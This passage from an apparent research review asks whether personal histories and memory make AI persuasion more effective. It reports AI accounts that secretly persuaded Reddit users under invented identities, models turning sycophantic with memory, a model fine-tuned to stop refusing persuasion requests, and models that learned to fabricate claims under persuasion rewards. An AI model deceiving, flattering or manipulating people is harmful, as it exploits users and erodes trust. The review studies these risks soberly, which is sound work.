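Nobody knows in advance what the ideal profile looks like, so the researchers judged profiles by how good the resulting predictions were. The profiler wrote many profiles from random groups of a person's old comments, and the researchers trained it to write more like the ones that led to the best predictions. They then scored each old comment by how well the profiles that used it had performed, and trained the first model to write questions that would find high-scoring comments. They left the predictor unchanged.

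The table shows two measures of the predictor's accuracy on 168 test posts. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes that the predictor found. AUC is the chance that the predictor rates a successful reply above an unsuccessful one, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | F1 without history | F1 with the new method | AUC without history | AUC with the new method |
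|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.346 | 0.400 | 0.568 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.328 | 0.466 | 0.654 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.642 | 0.630 |

With the larger Llama model, the best of three older methods for summarizing a person's history reached an F1 of 0.414, and giving the predictor the retrieved comments without a summary reached 0.418. With GPT-4o mini, all of these alternatives did worse than using no history.

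The larger Llama model's F1 rose by 42%, but its AUC rose much less: it ranked about 68 of every 100 pairs of replies correctly, up from 65. F1 also depends on how readily a predictor answers yes, so part of the increase could come from answering yes at a better rate rather than from telling good replies from bad ones more accurately. GPT-4o mini's F1 rose slightly even though its AUC fell.

Park and colleagues also tried GPT-5 as the predictor. Its F1 was 0.372 without history and 0.379 with profiles. But they had trained the profiler for GPT-4o mini, and one trained for GPT-5 might have helped more.

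Giving the predictor a longer history made its predictions worse. With the person's 10 latest posts and comments and no profile, the larger Llama model had an F1 of 0.370. This fell to 0.292 with 50 and 0.261 with 500, both below the 0.328 it had without any history. In theory, extra posts and comments should do no harm, but these models evidently couldn't filter out the irrelevant ones. The result shows why a longer memory doesn't automatically improve a system's predictions, though newer models may handle long texts better.

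### Do the same traits matter every time?

Profiles limited to demographics predicted persuasion poorly. The larger Llama model had an F1 of 0.384 with demographic profiles and 0.466 with the new profiles. The smaller one did no better with demographic profiles than without any history. This supports the view that experiments with demographic profiles used the wrong data.

Replacing demographics with another fixed list of traits might not solve the problem. Park and colleagues sorted the statements in each profile into five types, including values, personality and ways of thinking, and found that no type helped with every kind of post. With the smaller Llama model, for instance, more statements about values went with worse predictions for one kind of post about social and moral questions (a correlation of −0.55) but better predictions for some other posts (0.28). The six kinds of post had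 an average of only 28 test posts each, so the correlation of 0.28 could easily be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for −0.55.

Training the profiler improved the smaller Llama model's predictions for other topics but not for political posts. The researchers suspect that group identity dominates political persuasion. If so, a long record would add little beyond someone's party, which would fit the small gains in political experiments.

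The most useful parts of the record also depended on which model made the predictions. On average, two predictors shared only about 1.25 of their five highest-scoring old comments, and their rankings of all the comments were almost unrelated (correlations from −0.005 to 0.083). Park and colleagues conclude that each predictor needs its own profiles.

A less encouraging interpretation for a would-be persuader is that the scores disagree because they partly reflect quirks of the models, or noise, and not only facts about the person. If an old comment revealed something important about how to persuade its writer, it should help every competent predictor at least a little.

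### A record of past persuasion

Most personal records contain few examples of someone trying to change the person's mind. *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) studied 41 Change My View posters whose records contain many. Each had awarded at least 10 deltas between 2013 and 2022. On average, a poster's history included 28 conversations that had changed their view and 155 that had not. Such histories are close to the record of past responses that should, in theory, be most useful to a persuader.

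The researchers gave language models 133 test cases from 2023 and 2024. Each case mixed a reply that earned a delta with an average of 47.5 that didn't, and the model had to pick out the one that did. Without any history, six models put the right reply in their top three in 37% to 42% of cases.

Adding three of the person's recent exchanges to the context changed this share only slightly, by −1.6 to 1.7 percentage points. The full PRIME method raised it by 4 to 11 points. PRIME fine-tunes a small add-on to the model for each person, using their past responses, and trains the model to reason about that person before answering. With PRIME, the best model, Qwen2.5-14B, went from 41% to 52%.

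Some of that improvement came from learning what successful replies generally look like, rather than from information about the person. Successful replies averaged 200 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 106 for the others, so a model could improve by favoring longer replies for everyone.

To check this, the researchers replaced each person's history with somebody else's. Performance fell, so the models had learned something specific to the individual. But they still did better with a very different person's history than with none. The closest equivalent here to an untailored control is a model with the same training on other people's responses. The advantage over that model must be smaller than 4 to 11 points when the borrowed history comes from a very different person.

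Performance fell most when the borrowed history came from a similar person. Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang suggest that the models confidently applied the wrong preferences, because people who write about similar things can still find different replies convincing. The finding is tentative because the study had only 41 people. If it holds more widely, people differ in their responses more than comparisons between demographic groups suggest, and a persuader would need data about the individual to exploit those differences.

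### The University of Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested personalization on Change My View by secretly trying to persuade its users. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI accounts that posed as ordinary members. They randomly assigned each new post to one of three kinds of reply:

- Generic replies used only the text of the post.
- Personalized replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a language model had inferred from their last 100 posts and comments.
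- "Community aligned" replies came from a model fine-tuned on earlier replies that had earned deltas.

The researchers' preliminary summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports how often each kind earned a delta.

| Replies | Share that earned a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% (13% to 25%) |
| Generic | 16.8% (12% to 23%) |
| Community aligned | 9.0% (5% to 14%) |
| Human users | 2.7% (2% to 3%) |

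The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* correctly presented personalized AI as the most persuasive, but personalized replies beat human users by 15.3 percentage points and generic AI replies beat them by 14.1. If each group had about 160 posts, the 1.2-point gain from personalization amounts to two extra deltas (awards for changing a user's view), and the interval for the gain runs from roughly −7 to 10 points. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a useful gain from none.

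Deleted posts also weaken the comparison. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because they excluded posts that were later deleted. If one kind of reply made people more likely to delete their posts, the remaining groups would no longer be fully comparable.

The experiment also provides little evidence about long records, even though it drew on people's posting histories. The software reduced 100 posts and comments to five demographic facts, a profile no more detailed than those in the survey experiments. Posters on this forum also explain their opinions, so even the generic replies could respond to their reasons.

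The experiment provoked strong ethical objections. The users had not consented and didn't know that they were arguing with AI or that software was profiling them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts invented identities such as a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counselor. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the AI comments and found that 43% claimed some personal, professional or other identity. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts.

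The researchers wrote in their summary that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university gave a different account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It said the committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding. The lead researcher received a formal warning. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers decided "of their own accord" not to publish.

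The results are therefore available only in the preliminary summary, which went offline but is preserved in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit let the forum's moderators release the AI comments, but Jaidka and Ahmed note that the archive doesn't show which ones were personalized. So outside researchers can't use it to check the gain from personalization.

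### Memory can make a model more agreeable

A personal record can also change a model's answers when nobody has asked it to persuade. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models these conversations, or a memory profile based on them, and asked for advice about ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

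The table shows how often the models gave answers that didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Without context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
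| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Personal information may not be the only reason the models became more agreeable. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which could also have encouraged agreement. Artificial conversations with nothing about the students also made three of the models more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

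The researchers also asked two models to explain political issues. Having a student's past conversations didn't generally bring the explanations closer to the student's own views, but it did when the model could infer those views accurately. The students rated Claude Sonnet 4's description of their politics as at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases, and GPT-4.1 Mini's in 71%. Two weeks of ordinary use can therefore reveal a person's politics, but most political experiments gave the AI that information anyway.

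A model that shifts its answers toward the user's view isn't necessarily more persuasive. Suppose a resident rates her support for the driving charge at 20 out of 100. An assistant without memory argues for the charge, and her support rises 8 points, to 28. An assistant with memory has a note that she dislikes the charge, so it tells her that her objections are reasonable and mentions one small advantage. Her support rises only 2 points, to 22. She may prefer the second answer because it is closer to her own opinion, even though it persuaded her less.

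People's impressions might not reveal this difference. In the experiment by Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, for example, the chatbots that people rated most persuasive changed the fewest minds.

Agreement could still help a persuader indirectly. Conceding a point might make someone more willing to listen to the next one, and an agreeable assistant might earn trust that it could use later. Agreement could also strengthen opinions that people already hold. Jain and colleagues did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's beliefs, and they didn't instruct the models to argue for a position. They found that memory can make answers agree more with the user. This might work against an instruction to persuade, but their results don't show how much difference it would make.

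### From better prediction to larger gains

The Change My View studies give some reason to think that personal history contains information about persuasion that thin profiles miss. One result also suggests that a conversation may not fully replace that history. For comments within longer exchanges, all three of Park and colleagues' predictors did better with a profile than with the earlier messages. The larger Llama model, for example, had an F1 of 0.376 with the profile and 0.268 with the messages. But the researchers had trained the profiler for this task, while the predictor had to interpret the messages unaided.

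Even good predictions may not make an AI much more persuasive. Suppose an AI has written two replies, each with a 17% chance of changing someone's mind, which is about the rate for generic replies in the Zurich experiment. If the two chances are independent, exactly one reply would work in about 28% of cases, and the choice between them matters only in those cases. The 42% rise in F1 came with a rise in AUC from 0.65 to 0.68. If the AI therefore picked the right reply 68% of the time instead of 65%, its overall success rate would rise by about 0.8 percentage points.

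Having more replies to choose from would increase the gain if they differed in ways that mattered to the person. The human replies on Change My View come from many people with different ideas, whereas several drafts from one model may be very similar.

The predictions also rely on data that nobody randomized. Whether a poster gives a reply a delta depends partly on whether they read it, when it arrives and what others have already written. A profile might help predict who reads every reply or gives deltas generously without helping to choose the best message. PRIME avoids part of this problem by comparing replies to the same post, so differences in how generously people give deltas cancel out. It still can't show that a person would have changed their mind if the chosen reply had been the only one they saw.

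The UK political experiments tested whether prediction can improve persuasion when they used a reward model to choose replies, but their profiles contained little information about each person. To find out whether a long record works better, researchers would have to randomly assign whether the system can use each person's record, then measure how much people's opinions change.

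## Comparisons across model sizes and generations

A better AI model might gain more persuasiveness from a long personal record than the models tested so far. The usual argument for this, that newer models are more persuasive, doesn't establish it, because a model can become more persuasive to everyone without gaining anything extra from personal data.

### Model size and overall persuasion

The *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models without special training for persuasion. It measured a model's size by the computing power used in its initial training, which was roughly 64,000 times greater for the largest model than for the smallest. The persuasive effect rose by 1.59 percentage points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13) for each tenfold increase in computing power.

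That figure combines models from different companies, which use different methods after the initial training to teach their models to hold conversations and follow instructions. This later training can also affect how persuasive a model is, so the researchers gave a set of open models the same conversation training. Among these, the effect rose by 1.83 points per tenfold increase (1.42 to 2.25). The table shows six of these models from the first experiment.

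| Model | Computing power (smallest = 1) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 1 | 1.2 pp |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 23 | 5.4 pp |
| Llama 8B | 100 | 5.2 pp |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 180 | 6.3 pp |
| Llama 70B | 875 | 8.0 pp |
| Llama 405B | 5,060 | 8.7 pp |

Among models with their developers' own training, persuasiveness showed no reliable trend with computing power (0.32 points per tenfold increase, −1.18 to 1.85). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although both are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.50 points. The researchers treat the two versions as equal in size, so the difference probably came from later training. Their overall trend predicts a slightly smaller gain, 3.19 points, from 100 times more computing power.

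All of these models date from May 2025 or earlier. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models, most of them newer, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their two experiments, in August and November 2025, had 19,145 participants. In the first, conversations with AI raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points. A one-minute campaign video raised it by 13.5, but the chatbots wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, far more than such a video can contain. The percentage-point figures are changes in the share of supporters, so they can't be compared with points on a 0 to 100 scale.

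Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their ranking of the models only partly supports this. Grok 4 came last, even though its developer reported that it scored twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on an expert-level exam. The effect of the same instruction also varied by model. Telling a model to concentrate on information worked best in the *Science* study, but here it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, while slightly raising the effects of the other three models in that experiment.

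### Why AI beat expert debaters

In debating experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations in which an AI or a human tried to persuade one of 6,923 people. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. The AI moved political opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 8.2 more than ordinary people.

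The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After this, the AI was 4.1 points ahead. That lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). The limit didn't change the information the models could draw on, so their lead seems to depend on how much they can write in the time available.

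Other measurements also suggest that the volume of information matters. The limit cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. On a 100-point scale, people's ratings of the AI fell most for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, by about 12 points each. Their sense of being understood fell by 7 points. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%.

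The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, though. The coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the limited AI, which made 12. The limit also gave the AI less room to respond to what a person had said, so weaker tailoring within the conversation could explain some of its loss in persuasiveness.

The researchers describe no condition in which the AI received personal data, so these experiments can't measure a gain from personalization. The experiments do show that an AI can persuade better than experts without a profile of the person it is talking to. The AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, which were based on demographics, politics and psychology. Making more claims, which requires no personal data, seems to persuade most kinds of people.

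When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, usually about 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points.

### Does a stronger model gain more from a profile?

A stronger model might be better at picking out the useful parts of a profile. Existing models treat too many personal facts as relevant and can make worse predictions when given a longer history. But a stronger model might also learn more about the person from the conversation itself, so a profile would add less.

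The formula from the theory section can illustrate both possibilities, again with ten messages and a standard deviation of 2 pp. The values of r, which measures how well the model predicts people's responses, are invented.

| Model | r from conversation alone | r with a profile as well | Personalization gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.31 pp |
| Stronger model that is better at using profiles | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.92 pp |
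| Stronger model that is better at using conversations | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.15 pp |

In the last row, the total benefit of tailoring, from the profile and the conversation together, is 1.69 pp. This is nearly twice the weaker model's 0.92 pp, even though the personalization gain is half as large. A smaller personalization gain would therefore not show that AI had become worse at tailoring, because the AI might no longer need a stored profile to do it.

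No human experiment seems to have tested which of these happens. None of the 170 tables in the supplement to the *Science* study shows whether the gain changes with model size. The supplement does allow a rough comparison, because it reports the gain separately for models trained by the researchers and models trained by their developers. The developers' models were generally more persuasive. In three cases, both kinds of model took part in the same experiment with the same method. On average across these cases, the developers' models gained 0.19 pp less from personal data, with an interval from about 0.9 pp less to 0.5 pp more. Stronger models could therefore gain somewhat more, somewhat less or the same.

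A real difference might also be too small to detect. If personal data always made conversations about 5% more persuasive, as in that study, a tenfold increase in computing power would raise the personalization gain by only 0.08 pp. To have a good chance of detecting that difference between two groups of models, researchers would need more than 50 times as many conversations as the *Science* study had.

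Experiments from 2026 don't settle whether stronger models gain more from personal data. Chen and colleagues varied the model and the instructions but not personal data. The stock and flood-protection experiments varied personal data, but both used GPT-5.4 without a weaker model for comparison.

Indirect evidence is mixed too. If stronger models adapt better to what people say, the advantage of a conversation over a fixed message should grow. That advantage was slightly larger for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4o in the *Science* study, but the difference could easily be due to chance. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) measured persuasion in artificial environments instead of on people. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, raised scores by an average of 0.23 in static settings and 1.27 in dynamic ones, where it could adapt its strategy. This fits the idea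 that a capable model can tailor its arguments a lot during a conversation, although a longer exchange also gives it more chances to argue.

The Reddit predictions by Park and colleagues show no steady pattern either. Personal profiles helped the larger Llama model more than the smaller one but hardly helped GPT-5, though the researchers had not trained the profiles for that model.

### Training on results

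A model could also learn to use personal data by trial and error. Its developer could give it many people's profiles, let it talk with them, measure how far their opinions moved, and train it to do more of what worked on each kind of person.

The reward model in the *Science* study was a step in this direction. It learned from real changes of opinion, but it chose only among replies that followed the same assigned strategy, so it couldn't choose a story for one person and statistics for another. Hackenburg and colleagues think choosing across strategies would probably work better. That could matter especially for personalization, because people may differ more in how they respond to different strategies than in how they respond to versions of the same one.

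The reward model also had little data for learning individual differences. It had only about 80 training conversations per issue, and about half of them included personal data. This might be enough to learn that people generally respond to facts, but probably not to learn which argument about rent controls suits which kind of tenant. A company that could measure opinion changes among millions of users would have far more data.

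Training for persuasion can make a small model more persuasive overall. Using a reward model to choose replies raised Llama 8B's persuasive effect from about 6 to 9 points, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But this gain could come entirely from better arguments, with no improvement in tailoring.

A later experiment has the same ambiguity. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, randomly assigned 835 people to read neutral texts or texts that one of four models had personalized for them. They first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites to stop it from refusing requests to persuade. Further training on persuasive arguments increased its effect on attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. The training examples paired claims with arguments and contained no profiles, so the model probably improved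 at arguing rather than tailoring. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include untailored persuasive texts for comparison. Personalized texts from GPT-4 were no more persuasive than the neutral texts.

### Why simulated people can't replace human trials

Data on real changes of opinion are slow and expensive to collect, and can be dangerous to share. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most transcripts from the debating experiments, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. For these reasons, many researchers have one language model try to persuade another that plays a person.

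*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained a small model on 1,800 such scenarios. Each simulated person had a hidden psychological profile that included how they resist persuasion and how much they trust the persuader. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026), the persuader asked simulated people for donations. Versions of it that inferred the person's personality at each turn generally earned higher rewards than versions that didn't.

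Higher rewards in a simulation don't show that the same tailoring would work on people. The gain from personalization depends on how much people differ in what persuades them, and a simulation's designers build that difference in. If they tell a simulated person to respond according to a profile, a persuader that works out the profile will do better.

In an example from *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026), two people both find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. The promise of a better tent might persuade the first but not the second. If many real opinions work like this, a long record of someone's experiences could be much more useful for persuading them than a list of their beliefs. But the paper's 1,000 simulated people respond this way because the researchers designed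 them to, so the results don't show how common this is among real people.

The results also depend on which model simulates the person being persuaded. The same persuader, using the most successful of three methods, succeeded 37% of the time when DeepSeek simulated the people in *A Thousand Faces*, 49% with GPT-5 nano and 10% with a Qwen model. The model simulating the person also judged whether the persuasion had worked, so some of this variation may come from how strictly each model judged. On an older set of people, also simulated by DeepSeek, the persuader succeeded every time.

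Simulations do better when they use more information from real people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that some models could match people's average change in opinion, but only when researchers supplied the participants' real starting opinions. None of the models could reproduce those starting opinions on its own.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) added a Bayesian network to simulated people, which represents how a person's beliefs support one another and calculates how new arguments should change them. GPT-5.4 rated these simulated people 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for ordinary simulations. But personalization depends on predicting which argument would work best on a particular person, and a simulation can fail at this even if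 it seems human and gets the average change in belief right.

A persuader may also learn tricks that work mainly on language models. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for how far a simulated listener's belief moved. With a stubborn listener, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for one small model. The model also went from making up about one claim per game to more than six, and it began using phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief".

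Such tactics, learned from simulated listeners, may not work equally well on people. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that Llama 405B persuaded people no better when told to use made-up information than when told simply to use information (−0.73 pp, p = 0.157). This evidence is limited, because the first instruction made only slightly more of the model's claims inaccurate.

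## Trials lasting days or weeks with memory switched on or off

Simulated people can't show how someone's response to an assistant changes as the assistant learns about them. Researchers have to follow real people through repeated conversations and randomly assign who gets an assistant with memory. Two trials have done this. Both mainly measured how people felt about the AI and how they used it, so they test a step towards persuasion: whether memory makes people like an assistant more, feel closer to it or take its advice more readily.

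### Four weeks of weekday conversations

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly and independently varied three things:

- **Memory.** For 999 people, the AI received summaries of their earlier conversations and an instruction to use them. For another 997, every conversation started afresh.
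- **Topic.** Half of the participants discussed their emotions and personal lives. The other half debated UK policies, with the AI arguing in favour of each proposal.
- **Relationship-seeking behaviour.** The AI had one of five manners, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of their own and showed interest in the person.

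The memory worked much like memory in commercial AI assistants. After each conversation, GPT-4o summarized the person's circumstances, preferences and emotions, the advice the AI had given, and anything the AI had said about itself. From the second day, the software added these summaries to the AI's instructions, and it later combined them into weekly summaries.

### How the researchers set the AI's warmth

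The simplest way to make a chatbot warmer is to tell it to be warm, but users can undo this by asking for a different style. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces the next word. The researchers trained one more list of numbers, a steering vector, and added it to the activations at layer 31 of Llama 3.1 70B:

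new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers trained the vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the other less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite. The multiplier λ then set the direction and strength of the effect. The five versions in the trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 left the model unchanged.

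The researchers also simulated users who asked the AI to change its manner halfway through a conversation. On a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, models that had only been given instructions on how to behave shifted by about four points. The steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points, although this test used stronger settings (±1.5) than the trial did.

The vector that changed the model's warmth also changed its sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, so the effects of the warmer versions may come partly from their agreeing more.

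### Noticeable memory, small effects

People noticed the memory. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember their earlier conversations, those whose AI had memory gave an average answer of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the others. Memory changed little else. The table compares its effects with those of relationship-seeking behaviour, whose effect is the average of the two warm versions minus the average of the two cold ones. All outcomes are on 0 to 100 scales.

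| Outcome | Effect of memory | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable the AI was | Not significant | +5.44 |
| How engaging it was | Not significant | +7.40 |
| How helpful it was | Not significant | +0.22 (not significant) |
| More like a friend than a tool | +2.98 | +14.48 |
| How conscious AI seems | +4.53 | +11.01 |

Memory also had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health after the month. It slightly increased how much people saw the AI as a friend (95% interval 0.47 to 5.50), about a fifth as much as a warm manner did.

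These results count against the idea that memory persuades by making people like an assistant more. If it did, a month of obvious memory should have raised the likeability ratings. The results are much weaker evidence about tailoring, because a well-chosen argument can work without making people like the AI more. In the stock-picking experiment, for instance, personal facts changed people's rankings but not their trust in the adviser.

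A warm manner could also make an AI seem more personalized. Among people whose AI had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions seemed 13.2 points more personalized than the relationship-avoiding ones, roughly a quarter of the difference that memory made. Ratings of how personalized a conversation felt are therefore a poor guide to how much personal data the system used. This is another reason to be cautious about the US election study's finding that conversations with more personalized replies tended to be more persuasive, since those replies may also have been warmer.

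### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, compared memory with a detailed profile. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, asked people to discuss their relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had its own topic, such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. They analyzed the 992 people who finished all five sessions and passed at least one attention check, or about 330 in each of three groups:

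- The control group's AI had no personal information beyond what people said in that day's conversation.
- The memory group's AI received a summary of all the earlier sessions, updated after each one.
- The survey group's AI received the same profile every day, based on a questionnaire that people had completed before the trial.

The questionnaire took a typical participant 26 minutes. It covered personality, moral values, political views, recent life events, work, hobbies, upbringing and long-term goals. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the answers into a plain-English description, a far richer profile than any in the political experiments. Everyone completed the questionnaire, so the groups differed only in what the AI did with the answers.

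The AI in both personalized groups had instructions to use the information subtly, without announcing it. People still noticed, rating these versions as more personalized than the control by 0.67 standard deviations with memory and 0.79 with the survey profile.

The next table shows how much the control group's answers changed with each session, and how much faster or slower the personalized groups' answers changed. The units are points on the study's rating scales.

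| Outcome | Change per session, control | Extra change with memory | Extra change with survey profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the AI | +0.15 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Usefulness of the AI | +0.14 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Depth and intimacy of conversations | +0.11 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Willingness to take its advice | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

All the changes in the control group were statistically significant. Of the extra changes, only the faster rise in the survey group's willingness to take advice was significant (p = 0.046). People's ratings of the AI's competence also rose by 0.14 points per session, and this rise didn't differ between the groups.

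The standard error implies that memory changed closeness by between −0.03 and 0.09 points per session, while another session without memory added 0.15 points. Even at the top of that range, memory added less than talking with the AI again.

After the trial, both personalized groups agreed slightly less than the control group that it is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots, by 0.22 points with memory and 0.15 with the survey profile. Akbulut and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory and did not correct it for the number of outcomes they tested. Still, it is the opposite of what one would expect if personalization built trust.

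### The gap on the first day

The largest difference between the groups appeared after the first session, when people in both personalized groups were less willing to take the AI's advice. The gap was 0.34 points in the memory group (d = −0.35) and 0.39 points in the survey group (d = −0.41).

Akbulut and colleagues calculated d by dividing each difference by the standard deviation that remained after accounting for each person's usual level. This makes the gaps look larger than the more common calculation, which uses the ordinary standard deviation. The standard errors imply an ordinary standard deviation of about 1.4 or 1.5 points for people's answers, so both gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation.

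Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found it presumptuous for an AI to seem to know them before they had built any rapport. That could explain the survey group's reaction. But the gap was almost as large for the memory group on the first day, when its AI had no memories and so no more information about the person than the control group's AI had.

The instructions are a more likely cause, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The AI in both personalized groups had several paragraphs of instructions on how to personalize, and the control group's AI had none. According to these instructions, "very few of your responses should be generic and universally applicable", because the AI had so much information about the user. That was false on the first day in the memory group. A model told this when it has little information might make too much of the few things a person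 has said, or present guesses as fact. Of the prompts printed in the article, only the personalized ones also tell the AI to match the user's tone and avoid escalating emotions, although according to the article all groups' instructions were changed to prevent escalation.

If the instructions caused most of the gap in the memory group, they probably caused most of it in the survey group too. The survey data would then account for only the remaining 0.05 points, which could easily be due to chance. The same problem affects other experiments that add personal data together with an instruction to use it, including Kirk and colleagues' trial and the experiments on heart-rate data and sycophancy described earlier.

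The later sessions are a cleaner test of memory because the memory group's instructions stayed largely the same every day while the amount the AI remembered grew from nothing to four sessions. If the memories made advice more welcome, this group should have caught up with the control group. Its willingness to take advice rose by only 0.02 points more per session than the control group's, or 0.08 points over four further sessions, with an interval of roughly −0.12 to 0.28.

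The survey group gained 0.05 points per session on the control group, narrowing the gap to about 0.2 points by the fifth day. Its AI learned nothing new between sessions, so people probably got used to being advised this way. The memory group may have got used to it too, in which case the memories added less than 0.08 points. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the two personalized groups caught up at different speeds.

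### Accepting suggestions and revealing more

After the last session, Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a different task, finding alternative uses for a household item. The AI suggested uses, some plausible and some impossible, and participants decided which to accept. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers, but everyone received the full amount.

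The memory group accepted 0.48 more plausible suggestions than the control group (d = 0.17, p = 0.027). The survey group accepted 0.28 more, which was not statistically significant. Neither kind of personalization led people to accept more impossible suggestions.

This result is the closest either trial comes to showing that memory gives an AI more influence over what people do. The evidence is weak because the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons and the implied interval runs from 0.06 to 0.90 suggestions. Accepting a good idea is also different from giving up an opinion, and people who accept more of the plausible suggestions but no more of the impossible ones are using the AI sensibly.

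If the effect is real, tailoring probably doesn't explain it. The AI could learn little from a summary of someone's relationship problems about which uses of a household item would appeal to them. It is more likely that memory made people more willing to accept the AI's suggestions in general, because of their relationship with the AI rather than the content of its messages.

Memory may also have led people to reveal more. The number of pieces of personal information in participants' messages rose faster over the five days in the memory group than in the control group (p = 0.011, also uncorrected). It averaged 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group. People in the memory group didn't describe their conversations as any more intimate, so they may not have noticed they were revealing more.

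For a persuader, this could matter more than the stored notes themselves, because an assistant that gets people to say more has more information to use in the current conversation and to store for the next. But the average count differed by about 10%, so any such advantage would build up slowly.

### Effects of time and effects of memory

In both trials, people's feelings about the AI changed over time whether or not it remembered them. Researchers could easily mistake this change for an effect of memory. Suppose an assistant's arguments move its users by 8 pp when they first start using it and by 10 pp a year later, with or without memory. A company that looked only at users with memory would see persuasion grow by 2 pp as the records got longer. It would have to compare them with users without memory to find that the records had contributed nothing.

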